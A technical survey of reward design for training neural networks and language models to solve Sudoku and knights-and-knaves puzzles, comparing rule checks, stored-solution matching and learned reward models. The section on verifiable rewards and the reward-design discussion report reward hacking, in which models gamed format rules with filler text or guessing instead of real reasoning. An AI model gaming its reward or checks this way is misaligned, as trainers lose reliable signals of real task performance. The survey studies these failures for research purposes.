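# Constraint-satisfaction rewards for training neural solvers of logic puzzles, compared with learned reward models

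## Logic puzzles as constraint problems, and training a network by reward

A logic puzzle such as Sudoku consists of unknowns, rules that relate them, and clues that let a solver work out the unknowns by reasoning alone. Machine-learning researchers use these puzzles to train and test neural networks, partly because a short program can check whether an answer obeys the rules, often with far less work than finding the answer. That check can supply a simple training reward, which is 1 if the network's answer satisfies every rule and 0 otherwise. The main alternative is a learned reward model, a second network that predicts how good an answer is.

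### Sudoku and the constraint satisfaction problem

Computer scientists describe puzzles of this sort as constraint satisfaction problems. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which a problem consists of a set of variables, a set of allowed values for each variable (its domain), and a set of constraints. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) defines a constraint as a function that takes the values of some of the variables and returns true or false. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and makes every constraint true. A problem can have no solution or more than one.

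In 9×9 Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells and the domain of each is the digits 1 to 9. *Image Detection and Digit Recognition to solve Sudoku* (2019) counts 27 "all different" constraints, one for each row, column and 3×3 box. Each of these units has nine cells, so "all different" means that each digit appears exactly once. The same rules can also be written as 810 pairs of cells that must differ, since every cell shares a unit with 20 others.

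The clues, which are the digits printed in the grid at the start, must also be encoded. One can add a constraint for each, of the form "this cell equals 7", or shrink the domain of a clue cell to its one permitted value, as *Signed p-adic Residual Encodings of Finite-Domain All-Different Systems* (2026) does. Both methods give the same solutions. Without the clues, any correctly completed Sudoku grid would count as a solution to any puzzle, because all such grids satisfy the 27 unit constraints.

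### A knights-and-knaves puzzle

The second puzzle type, knights and knaves, has far fewer variables. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and a visitor to their island must work out who is which. The logician Raymond Smullyan named the genre in 1978. Suppose the visitor meets two islanders, A and B. A says "B is a knave", and B says "we are both knights".

If A is a knight, A's statement is true, so B is a knave. B's claim that both are knights is then false, as a knave's statement must be, so this case is consistent. If A is a knave, A's statement is false, so B is a knight and B's claim must be true. But that would make A a knight, which contradicts the assumption that A is a knave. The only solution is that A is a knight and B is a knave.

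This too is a constraint satisfaction problem, with two variables, two values each and one constraint per speaker. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, write the constraint in general form: a person is a knight if and only if that person's statement is true. With *A* standing for "A is a knight" and *B* for "B is a knight", the example becomes

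$$(A \Leftrightarrow \neg B)\;\wedge\;(B \Leftrightarrow (A \wedge B)).$$

Of the four possible assignments, only *A* true and *B* false makes the formula true.

### Symbolic solvers and neural solvers

A symbolic solver finds solutions by exact logical search, without learning. For knights and knaves puzzles, exhaustive search is enough. Xie and colleagues wrote a solver that checks every assignment (4 for two islanders, 256 for eight) and counts how many satisfy the formula. They kept a puzzle for their dataset only if exactly one did.

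Trying every possible way to fill a Sudoku grid is impractical, since a grid with 50 empty cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, about 5 × 10^47. The usual method is backtracking search, which fills one cell at a time, tests the constraints after each step, and undoes its latest choice when a constraint fails. Given enough time, this search either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

A neural solver has no such guarantee. It is a network, with parameters adjusted in training, that takes a puzzle and proposes an answer. There are two main designs. One fills the whole grid at once. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), produces a complete grid and then revises it for up to 16 rounds. Its Sudoku version is a two-layer network of about 5 million parameters. The other design is a language model, which reads the puzzle as text and writes its answer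 one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually after some written reasoning. One wrong token can spoil the answer. A language model could also write and run a search program, but then the program would be solving the puzzle, not the network. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) excluded program synthesis and symbolic search from its tests of language models to measure them as plain neural solvers.

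### Imitating stored solutions

The older way to train either design is imitation. A symbolic solver or puzzle generator supplies the solution in advance, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to it. For a grid-filling network, the loss is a sum over cells, so a grid with 80 correct digits and one mistake gets a much lower loss than a grid of random digits.

This works well on Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard grids, and it completely solved 87.4% of about 423,000 test puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier and larger network, solved 55.0%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports 88.3% for a retrained Tiny Recursive Model and 3.8 points more for a simpler design. It also lists variants of the same family that reach up to 99.90%. Training uses the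 correctness of the whole answer only in a side task, in which a small extra output learns to predict whether the current grid is exactly correct. That prediction is used to decide when to move on to another puzzle.

A network trained by imitation may merely memorise its examples. Xie and colleagues tested this by training two language models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on knights-and-knaves puzzles, with 1,000 puzzles for each group size from three to eight people. They then altered one statement, or part of one, in puzzles the models had seen, so that the solution changed. For roughly half of the eight-person training puzzles, a model solved the original but did not consistently solve it after such small changes, which indicates heavy memorisation. The models also learned the rules, since training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes, even when the models saw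 only final answers.

Imitation can work, but it needs a stored solution for every training puzzle, and stored reasoning too if a language model is to copy the reasoning. The case for training by reward is that it needs only a way to accept or reject a finished answer. The network makes its own attempts and learns from the results.

### The policy gradient

In this setting the network is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers. A language model is already a policy. A grid-filling network becomes one if the trainer samples each digit from the network's probabilities for that cell, instead of taking the most likely digit as in ordinary use.

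The training rule is the policy gradient. In words: sample some answers, make those that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable, in proportion to the difference. As a formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,A(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here *x* is the puzzle, *y* a sampled answer, θ the network's parameters, π_θ(*y* | *x*) the probability of that answer, and *J* the average reward that training is meant to increase. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes *y* more likely. The advantage *A*(*y*) sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative value reverses the direction. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, to Ronald Williams.

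The formula follows from the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The average reward is the sum over all answers of probability times reward, so its gradient is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. A trainer can estimate this gradient by running the policy and scoring its answers, without differentiating the reward. The reward can therefore be a yes-or-no program, even though its output jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope.

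*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes REINFORCE as supervised learning in which the labels are the network's own actions, weighted by how good they turned out to be. Imitating a solved puzzle gives the network a correct digit for every cell, whereas a 0/1 reward gives it one bit about the entire answer. A Sudoku with one wrong cell therefore earns 0. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), by Srivastava and Aggarwal, points out that such a reward treats an almost correct answer the same as complete nonsense. In language models, the simpler algorithms also apply one advantage to every token of an answer, whether the reasoning step it belongs to is sound or faulty.

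### Comparing answers within a group

"Better than expected" needs a reference level. With raw 0/1 rewards and no reference level, wrong answers would contribute nothing and the network would learn only from its successes. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes individual estimates less noisy. Some algorithms train a further network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of *G* answers to the same puzzle and compares them with one another:

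$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group-relative advantage is an answer's reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards can come from any source, though *DeepSeekMath* described the algorithm using a learned reward model.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the puzzle of A and B, and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (The code in Lambert's book uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) expresses the advantage in terms of *q*, the fraction of the group that is right. This simplifies to √((1 − *q*)/*q*) for a right answer and −√(*q*/(1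 − *q*)) for a wrong one. The other rows below are calculated from these formulas.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A lone success on a hard puzzle is thus strongly reinforced. Much of that reinforcement comes from the division, without which the one right answer in eight would get +0.875. Some researchers drop the division because it gives extra weight to puzzles that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. As Lambert notes, dropping it also weakens the signal from hard puzzles where a single attempt succeeded.

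When all eight answers are wrong, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), so the policy learns nothing from that puzzle. The parameters may still move a little, because many versions of the objective, including the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), penalize drift from a frozen reference model, but this penalty provides no information about the puzzle. A group of eight right answers also has zero advantage, but this matters less because the policy can already solve the puzzle.

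How often this happens depends on the policy's chance *p* of solving the puzzle in one attempt. If attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% of groups of 16 are entirely wrong at *p* = 0.1, and 2.8% at *p* = 0.2. With groups of eight, 43% are entirely wrong at *p* = 0.1.

The two example puzzles are at opposite ends of this scale. With two islanders there are four possible answers, so guessing gets two of eight right on average, and even an untrained policy receives a usable signal. With eight islanders a guess is right once in 256 tries on average, and about 97% of groups of eight guesses contain no correct answer. For a Sudoku with 50 empty cells, guessing will in practice never earn a reward. Training with a 0/1 reward therefore has to start with a network that already solves some of its puzzles some of the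 time, or with puzzles small enough that guessing sometimes works.

### Verifiable rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic correctness check. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented recipe for training language models. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to mathematics problems and to tasks where a program can check whether the model followed instructions. The verifier is the program or model that accepts or rejects the answer.

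Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. For example, a Sudoku verifier that checks only the 27 unit constraints will accept a grid that satisfies them but overwrites a clue. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses the stock example of a program that compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2".

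What counts as a mistake depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. By that standard, the small knights-and-knaves puzzle is a poor test because a quarter of blind guesses pass.

Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate it because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, disagree, arguing that training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, whether or not the designer intended it. Srivastava and Aggarwal's view is close to right for a complete Sudoku check, because a grid that passes all the constraints and keeps the clues is a solution by definition. Their view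 is much less convincing when the reward also covers something the puzzle's constraints do not define.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on knights and knaves puzzles. To make the model reason before answering, they based part of the reward on the layout of the response, with reasoning in one marked block and the conclusion in another. Under their early rules, the model skipped the reasoning block, moved its reasoning into the answer block, or guessed repeatedly. Sometimes it restated the question or wrote a stock phrase such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. The researchers gradually tightened the rules, for instance by requiring each marker to appear exactly once and in the right order, and came to regard the result as nearly unhackable. Most of these tricks exploited the layout rules rather than the logic of the puzzle. The rules were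 a proxy for genuine reasoning, which the program could not check directly.

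## Three ways to score an answer: rule check, stored solution and learned reward model

### Checking a Sudoku against its rules

A language model answers in text, usually a stretch of reasoning with a grid at the end, so a rule check must locate the grid before it can test anything. For a 9×9 Sudoku the program runs through five steps:

1. Extract the answer, which is the text between the markers that the prompt told the model to put around it. If there is no such text, return 0.
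2. Parse the answer into nine rows of nine. Unless it has exactly 81 digits, all from 1 to 9, return 0.
3. Compare every clue cell with the printed puzzle. If a clue has changed, return 0.
4. Collect the nine digits of each row, column and box. If a digit repeats in any of these 27 units, return 0.
5. Return 1.

Step 4 reads 27 × 9 = 243 cells and step 3 reads at most 81, so the check takes a few hundred simple operations, and it never uses the solution. Without step 3, a policy could memorise one completed grid and get full reward on every Sudoku. The check for a knights-and-knaves puzzle is shorter. It substitutes the proposed roles into each speaker's formula and returns 1 if every formula is true.

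The first two steps can be done in different ways. The Sudoku reward in *DiffThinker* (2025) gathers all the digits in the output and gives 0 unless there are 81 of them, so an answer that labels its lines "Row 1", "Row 2" and so on scores 0 even if the grid is right. *GDSD* (2026), which uses 4×4 puzzles, is more lenient. It takes the digits from the last marked answer, pads a short answer with zeros and cuts a long one to 16 digits. A correct grid followed by stray digits therefore keeps its full reward, but if the first digit is missing, the later digits all move one place and the answer loses most of its reward. In *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (2025), the model writes its solution as triplets of row, column and value. The parser ignores any cell given two different values, because otherwise a model could list several digits for one cell and get credit if one of them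 was right.

### Matching a stored solution

Answer matching replaces steps 3 and 4 with a single comparison between the model's grid and the stored solution. *AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison, cell by cell, to score a model that solves Sudoku from pictures. The stored solutions come from a symbolic solver, which also throws out every puzzle with more than one solution. The generator makes about 3,000 puzzles in roughly a minute on an ordinary processor.

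Answer matching and a complete rule check score every grid the same if the puzzle has exactly one solution and the stored grid is correct, because only that grid can pass the rule check. A wrong stored grid is a worse problem than multiple solutions, because it makes answer matching reject every correct grid and reward an incorrect one.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, combine the two methods. Their policy is a diffusion model, a network that fills the empty cells with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a grid is left. With *y* for the finished grid and *a* for the stored answer, the reward is

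$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the only solution and } y=a,\\ 1 & \text{if there are several solutions and } y \text{ passes the rule check},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A solver or other exact algorithm computes *a* once, before training. The split is a matter of convenience, since the rule check would have given the same rewards on every Sudoku. Comparing two grids takes almost no compute. Zhang and colleagues note that checking the rules takes more, but still far less than solving the puzzle again. Their sampler also keeps the clue cells fixed while it removes the noise, so step 3 of the check is redundant. Training with this reward raised accuracy on all four of their Sudoku collections.

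### Learning a reward from comparisons

A learned reward model starts from judgments. A person, or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then fits a network *r* that gives every response a single number, with higher numbers for the responses that judges tend to pick. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

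$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the judge picks *a*, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The loss, which Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, write out, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's actual choice, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\text{chosen}})-r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big].$$

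The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The gradient is about seven times as large in the second case, so the pairs that the network ranks incorrectly have the most influence on training.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and no particular score means "correct". This doesn't matter when the policy learns from group-relative advantages, which subtract the mean. However, getting a yes-or-no verdict from such a model requires choosing a threshold, and a higher threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones.

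*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained two reward models. For the first, which scores helpfulness, an earlier language model compared pairs of responses. It judged each pair four times with the two responses in random order, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. The company averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear gap. It also made sure that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus an output that produces the score. Reward models can also be trained without pairs. The second one, for safety, learned from 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

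One could train a reward model for Sudoku too, using pairs of correct and incorrect grids. A rule check would supply the labels, so the network would be a slow approximation of a program the trainer already has.

A learned verifier is similar to a learned reward model but returns a verdict instead of a preference score. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of the question, the response and a reference answer that returns 1 if the response agrees with the reference. The verifier may be a model trained for this task or a general language model with suitable instructions, and it may see the whole response or only the extracted answer. Process reward models instead score single steps of the reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formalises a yes-or-no version, in which the verifier receives the problem and the steps so far and returns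 YES if the latest step follows from what came before. It accepts a chain of reasoning if every step gets a YES, and otherwise reports the position of the first NO. The paper treats false positives as the more serious error because later steps build on the wrong step, whereas after a false negative the system can ask for another attempt. Such a verifier could catch a correct Sudoku grid reached by guesswork, which no check of the final grid can do. However, the paper acknowledges that its basic definition does not test for progress, so the verifier can accept a chain of valid steps that lead nowhere.

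### How the three compare

| | Rule check | Answer matching | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | The puzzle's rules and clues | One stored solution | Past judgments or labels |
| Data needed | The puzzle alone | A solution for every puzzle | Many judged responses (66,000 pairs for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*) |
| Unfamiliar answers | Accepts any valid one | Accepts only the stored one | Extrapolates from its training data |
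| Typical error | Rejects what it cannot parse; accepts too much if a rule is missing | Rejects valid alternatives and odd formats | Gives wrong answers high scores when they resemble good ones |
| Running cost | A few hundred simple operations for a Sudoku | At most 81 comparisons for a Sudoku | A pass through a neural network for each answer |
| Range of tasks | Tasks with complete formal rules | Tasks with one agreed answer | Anything that people or models can judge |

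The row on errors lists only tendencies. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its family.

Unfamiliar answers matter more in training than in ordinary testing, because the policy keeps changing. A reward model learns from responses collected beforehand, and after thousands of updates the policy may write quite different ones. Whether a Sudoku grid obeys the rules, by contrast, doesn't depend on what produced it. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its mathematics, coding and logic tasks for similar reasons. It had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Even on general tasks, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage,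 because longer use risked reward hacking.

A learned reward model, though, can score answers where no formal rules exist, which the other two methods cannot. A rule check cannot test whether an explanation is clear or a reply is helpful, and there is no single right reply to store. DeepSeek used its learned models for these tasks.

One task in Zhang and colleagues lies in between. The network receives a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and must predict how the same person ranked four others. A rule check can confirm that the output is a proper ranking, but all 24 possible orders pass. Only a stored answer or a model of people's tastes can show which order is right.

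### Rewards for format

A rule check returns 0 when it cannot find a grid in the response, so trainers often reward a readable layout separately. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues gave +1 or −1 for format, plus 2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. A response in the right layout thus totals 3 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, while a response with a broken layout and no readable answer totals −3. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 for format and 1 for correctness, and scores correctness only if the format is right.

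A small format reward can affect training more than its designer intended. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but seven have the right layout and earn 0.1, while the eighth earns 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1, so the seven get an advantage of +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65, the same as if seven answers had solved the puzzle and one had failed. When puzzles are too hard for the policy, it therefore learns only layout from the reward. This is useful early in training but pointless once the policy has learned the format.

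### Partial credit

A trainer can give a graded reward, with partial credit, instead of a binary reward of 1 or 0. There are two obvious ways to compute a graded reward for Sudoku.

Counting satisfied units needs only the rules, but the count is a poor guide to how close a grid is to the solution. Changing one cell of a solved grid breaks its row, column and box, which leaves 24 of 27 units correct. Swapping two digits that share both a row and a box breaks only two columns, so a grid with two wrong cells scores higher, at 25. Writing 1 to 9 in order in every row satisfies 9 units, though it requires no reasoning and ignores the clues. If each row also starts one digit later than the row above, the columns are correct too, for a total of 18. A policy is far more likely to find such patterns than a solution.

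Counting correct cells requires a stored solution but is harder to exploit. If a model fills every row with 1 to 9 in order, each column repeats a single digit nine times. The solution has that digit in the column once, so exactly 9 of the 81 cells match. This kind of reward is common for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in its positions over several rounds. *GDSD* and *Informed Masking* (2026) both use the fraction of originally empty cells that the model fills correctly. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) does the same, so five correct cells out of eight give a reward of 0.625. The reward in *DiffThinker* counts all 81 cells, including the clues, so on a puzzle with 31 clues, copying them is enough for a reward of 0.38.

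Partial credit is proposed because the policy learns nothing from a group of wrong answers under a binary reward, a problem that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls an exploration bottleneck. *Beyond Interpolation* (2025) reports this problem in practice. Its small graph networks for logic puzzles learned slowly and performed poorly when rewarded only for solving the puzzle. The replacement reward gives credit for partial progress, and one version does not count any cell that is part of a rule violation.

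In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared binary and graded rewards for training a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. The model initially solved 66.1% of mazes and 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles, in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that must not cross and must fill the grid. After 1,000 steps with a binary reward, it solved 72.9% of mazes but still only 2.5% of FlowFree puzzles. At a 2.4% success rate, at least two thirds of the groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so most of the computation was wasted. With a graded reward, the model solved 7.9% of FlowFree puzzles, while its 72.2% on mazes was about the same as with the binary reward. The graded reward for FlowFree adds scores for valid paths, untouched dots, connected colours and a full grid. The gain is a little surprising, because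 a video in which nothing happens would still earn 0.35 for untouched dots. For mazes, the graded reward multiplies the score for reaching the goal by the score for respecting the walls, so doing well on only one earns little.

*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trains language models to put the parts of a document back in order. For one model, rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit, but for another it worked much worse.

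On Sudoku itself the evidence points the other way. In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward, after a short warm-up on worked examples:

| Share of test puzzles solved | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the warm-up only | 49% | 7% | 2% | 20% |
| Partial credit | 59% | 13% | 0% | 24% |
| Binary reward | 89% | 65% | 22% | 59% |

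Their explanation is that partial credit reinforces grids that look right locally but cannot be completed. The gap on 9×9 puzzles probably overstates the harm from partial credit, because their training method moves on to a harder group of puzzles only when the model fully solves between 30% and 80% of that group. The partial-credit model solved 13% of 6×6 puzzles, so it may never have reached 9×9. This does not explain the gap on 4×4 puzzles.

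That schedule also explains how a binary reward could work. With the same reward but no schedule, the model solved 4% of 9×9 puzzles. The alternative to a schedule is to sample hard puzzles and discard every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. When the policy solves a puzzle once in 100 tries, only 7.7% of groups of eight are kept, so getting one useful group takes about 100 attempts. Choosing puzzles of the right difficulty takes fewer attempts, provided that easier puzzles exist.

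In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when partial credit hurts training. In their simplest model, the policy gradient raises the policy's score for an answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and all others have reward −1. The mean reward is then −0.818. The best answer has the larger advantage, 1.818 against 1.618, but the mediocre answer's score rises 89 times as fast because that answer is 100 times as probable. Soon the policy almost always produces the mediocre answer, the mean reward approaches 0.8, and the gradient toward the best answer becomes very small. They prove that the delay in reaching the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre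 answer the lowest reward keeps the policy from getting stuck on it.

They also tested the idea on a language model that had to satisfy two constraints on its writing at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit of 0.5 for each could teach the model only the easy one, while a binary reward could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the binary reward failed.

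It is unclear how far this carries over to Sudoku. For each solution, a puzzle with 50 empty cells has 400 grids with exactly one wrong cell, and each would earn 0.98. Training could get stuck on these grids, but they share nearly all their digits with the solution, and Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer need not get in the way when it resembles the best one in the features that the policy uses. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a language model that writes out its reasoning can get stuck in this way. It is weaker evidence about networks that fill a whole grid at once, where correcting one cell is a small change.

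A learned reward model can also distinguish between answers that a rule check scores the same. Tao and colleagues use a rule-based checker to sort answers to a mathematics problem into right and wrong, then a learned model to rank the answers within each set. Wrong answers get rewards between −α and α, and right ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. As long as α + β is below 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the model being trained can still learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. On problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3, against 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the learned model alone. Part of that gain probably comes from right answers that the checker had wrongly rejected. A complete Sudoku check rejects no readable right answer, so for Sudoku the learned model could only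 rank wrong grids, and it would have to judge which of them came from better reasoning.

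## What complexity theory says about the cost of checking and solving

Checking a Sudoku grid takes a few hundred operations, and that number grows only moderately as the grid gets larger. No known method of solving Sudoku is guaranteed to scale this well. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, makes this difference precise. It also identifies questions about puzzles whose answers no known program can always check quickly.

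### NP and the general Sudoku

If the answer to "does this puzzle have a solution?" is yes, a solution proves it, and a short program can check that proof, which is called a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition doesn't require an efficient way to find the certificate, or any certificate when the answer is no.

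These classes describe how the work grows with puzzle size, so applying them to Sudoku requires a version that can be any size. General Sudoku has an n²×n² grid, n² different digits and boxes of n×n cells, with n = 3 for the ordinary puzzle. The grid has n⁴ cells, each in one row, one column and one box, so the check makes 3n⁴ reads. That is 243 reads for a 9×9 grid, 768 for 16×16 and 1,875 for 25×25. Comparing the grid with the clues adds at most n⁴ more. The number of ways to fill the grid grows far faster, from roughly 10^38 for a 9×9 grid to 10^436 for a 25×25 one when about half the cells are empty.

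No known method solves every general Sudoku in polynomial time. Yato and Seta (2003) proved in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for general Sudoku would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The question is still open, but most researchers expect that no such method exists.

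Printed Sudokus are guaranteed to have only one solution, but this does not make them much easier to solve in the worst case. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games and puzzles, applies a theorem by Valiant and Vazirani to show that a polynomial-time method for uniquely solvable Sudokus would give fast randomized methods for every problem in NP.

### Why ordinary Sudoku is easy anyway

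These results do not imply that 9×9 puzzles are hard. *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that NP-completeness concerns the general family, and that the theory does not apply directly to a puzzle of one fixed size. *Nonrepetitive Paths and Cycles in Graphs with Application to Sudoku* notes that plain backtracking solves most 9×9 puzzles quickly, and Zhang and colleagues call such problems trivial for computers.

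Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, tested 32,000 uniquely solvable puzzles, 500 for each number of clues from 17 to 80. Two elementary rules were enough to complete 29,658 of them. One fills a cell when only one digit can go there, and the other places a digit when only one cell in a row, column or box can hold it. Two standard solvers completed all 32,000 puzzles and recorded no branching, because their preliminary simplifications and deductions were enough to solve them. Within ten seconds per puzzle, they also solved 64 much harder puzzles on which neither elementary rule can make even a first move.

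How much work a solver does also depends on how the programmer encodes the puzzle. One of the solvers needed no search when each variable stood for "this cell contains this digit". When each variable was a number from 1 to 9, with inequalities to keep pairs of cells different, it needed a median of about 43,000 linear programming steps on puzzles with 17 clues. Williams found that renaming the digits, which leaves the logic of a puzzle unchanged, could change the count by thousands. Sudoku's NP-completeness is therefore a poor guide to how much work any particular puzzle takes.

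The gap between checking and solving matters more for larger grids and harder families of puzzles. Even for these, NP-completeness implies only that some instances are hard (assuming P and NP differ), so the puzzles a particular generator produces may all be easy.

### Making puzzles without solving them

A training run needs many puzzles, and a generator can produce them without a solver. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 400 puzzle and algorithm tasks for training language models, makes a grid puzzle by blanking some cells of a randomly sampled complete grid. The original grid guarantees at least one solution. The same method works for calculus, where the generator differentiates a function, which is routine, and the model must recover the function from the derivative, which can be difficult.

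Zeng and colleagues argue that when solutions take little computation to check, checking can provide training signals that imitation cannot, since the trainer need not be able to solve the problem. Their Sudoku example supports this less well than it first appears, because the puzzle generator already has a complete solution and could store it as an answer to imitate. The generator does not, however, have the reasoning that leads from the clues to the solution. The argument is stronger for problems that nobody built around a known answer, such as finding a route that visits every point of an arbitrary network exactly once.

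A puzzle made by blanking cells in a finished grid can still have more than one solution. Suppose the grid has a 1 and a 2 in one row, and a 2 and a 1 in the same two columns of another row, and that the four cells lie in only two boxes. Exchanging the 1s and 2s leaves every row, column and box complete, so if the generator blanks all four cells, the puzzle has at least two solutions. Williams proves that four is the smallest number of cells in which two finished grids can differ. A Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, but whether 17 or more are enough depends on where they are.

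A generator that must guarantee a unique solution, for instance because answer matching would reject any other valid one, usually runs the solver again to check for a second solution each time it removes a clue. Williams built the puzzles with 24 or more clues this way. For puzzles with fewer clues, the generator rearranged uniquely solvable puzzles from an existing collection in ways that preserve the rules, and added correct clues where needed. Neither change can create a second solution, so this method makes new unique puzzles from existing ones without searching.

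### What checking costs in a training run

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 Sudokus, samples 8 answers to each, and goes through the set 10 times. Answer matching needs a solver to run once per puzzle, or 10,000 times. A rule check runs on every answer, or 800,000 times. At 243 cell reads per check, that is about 194 million reads. Also comparing each answer with the puzzle's clues, of which there are at most 81, would add up to a third more.

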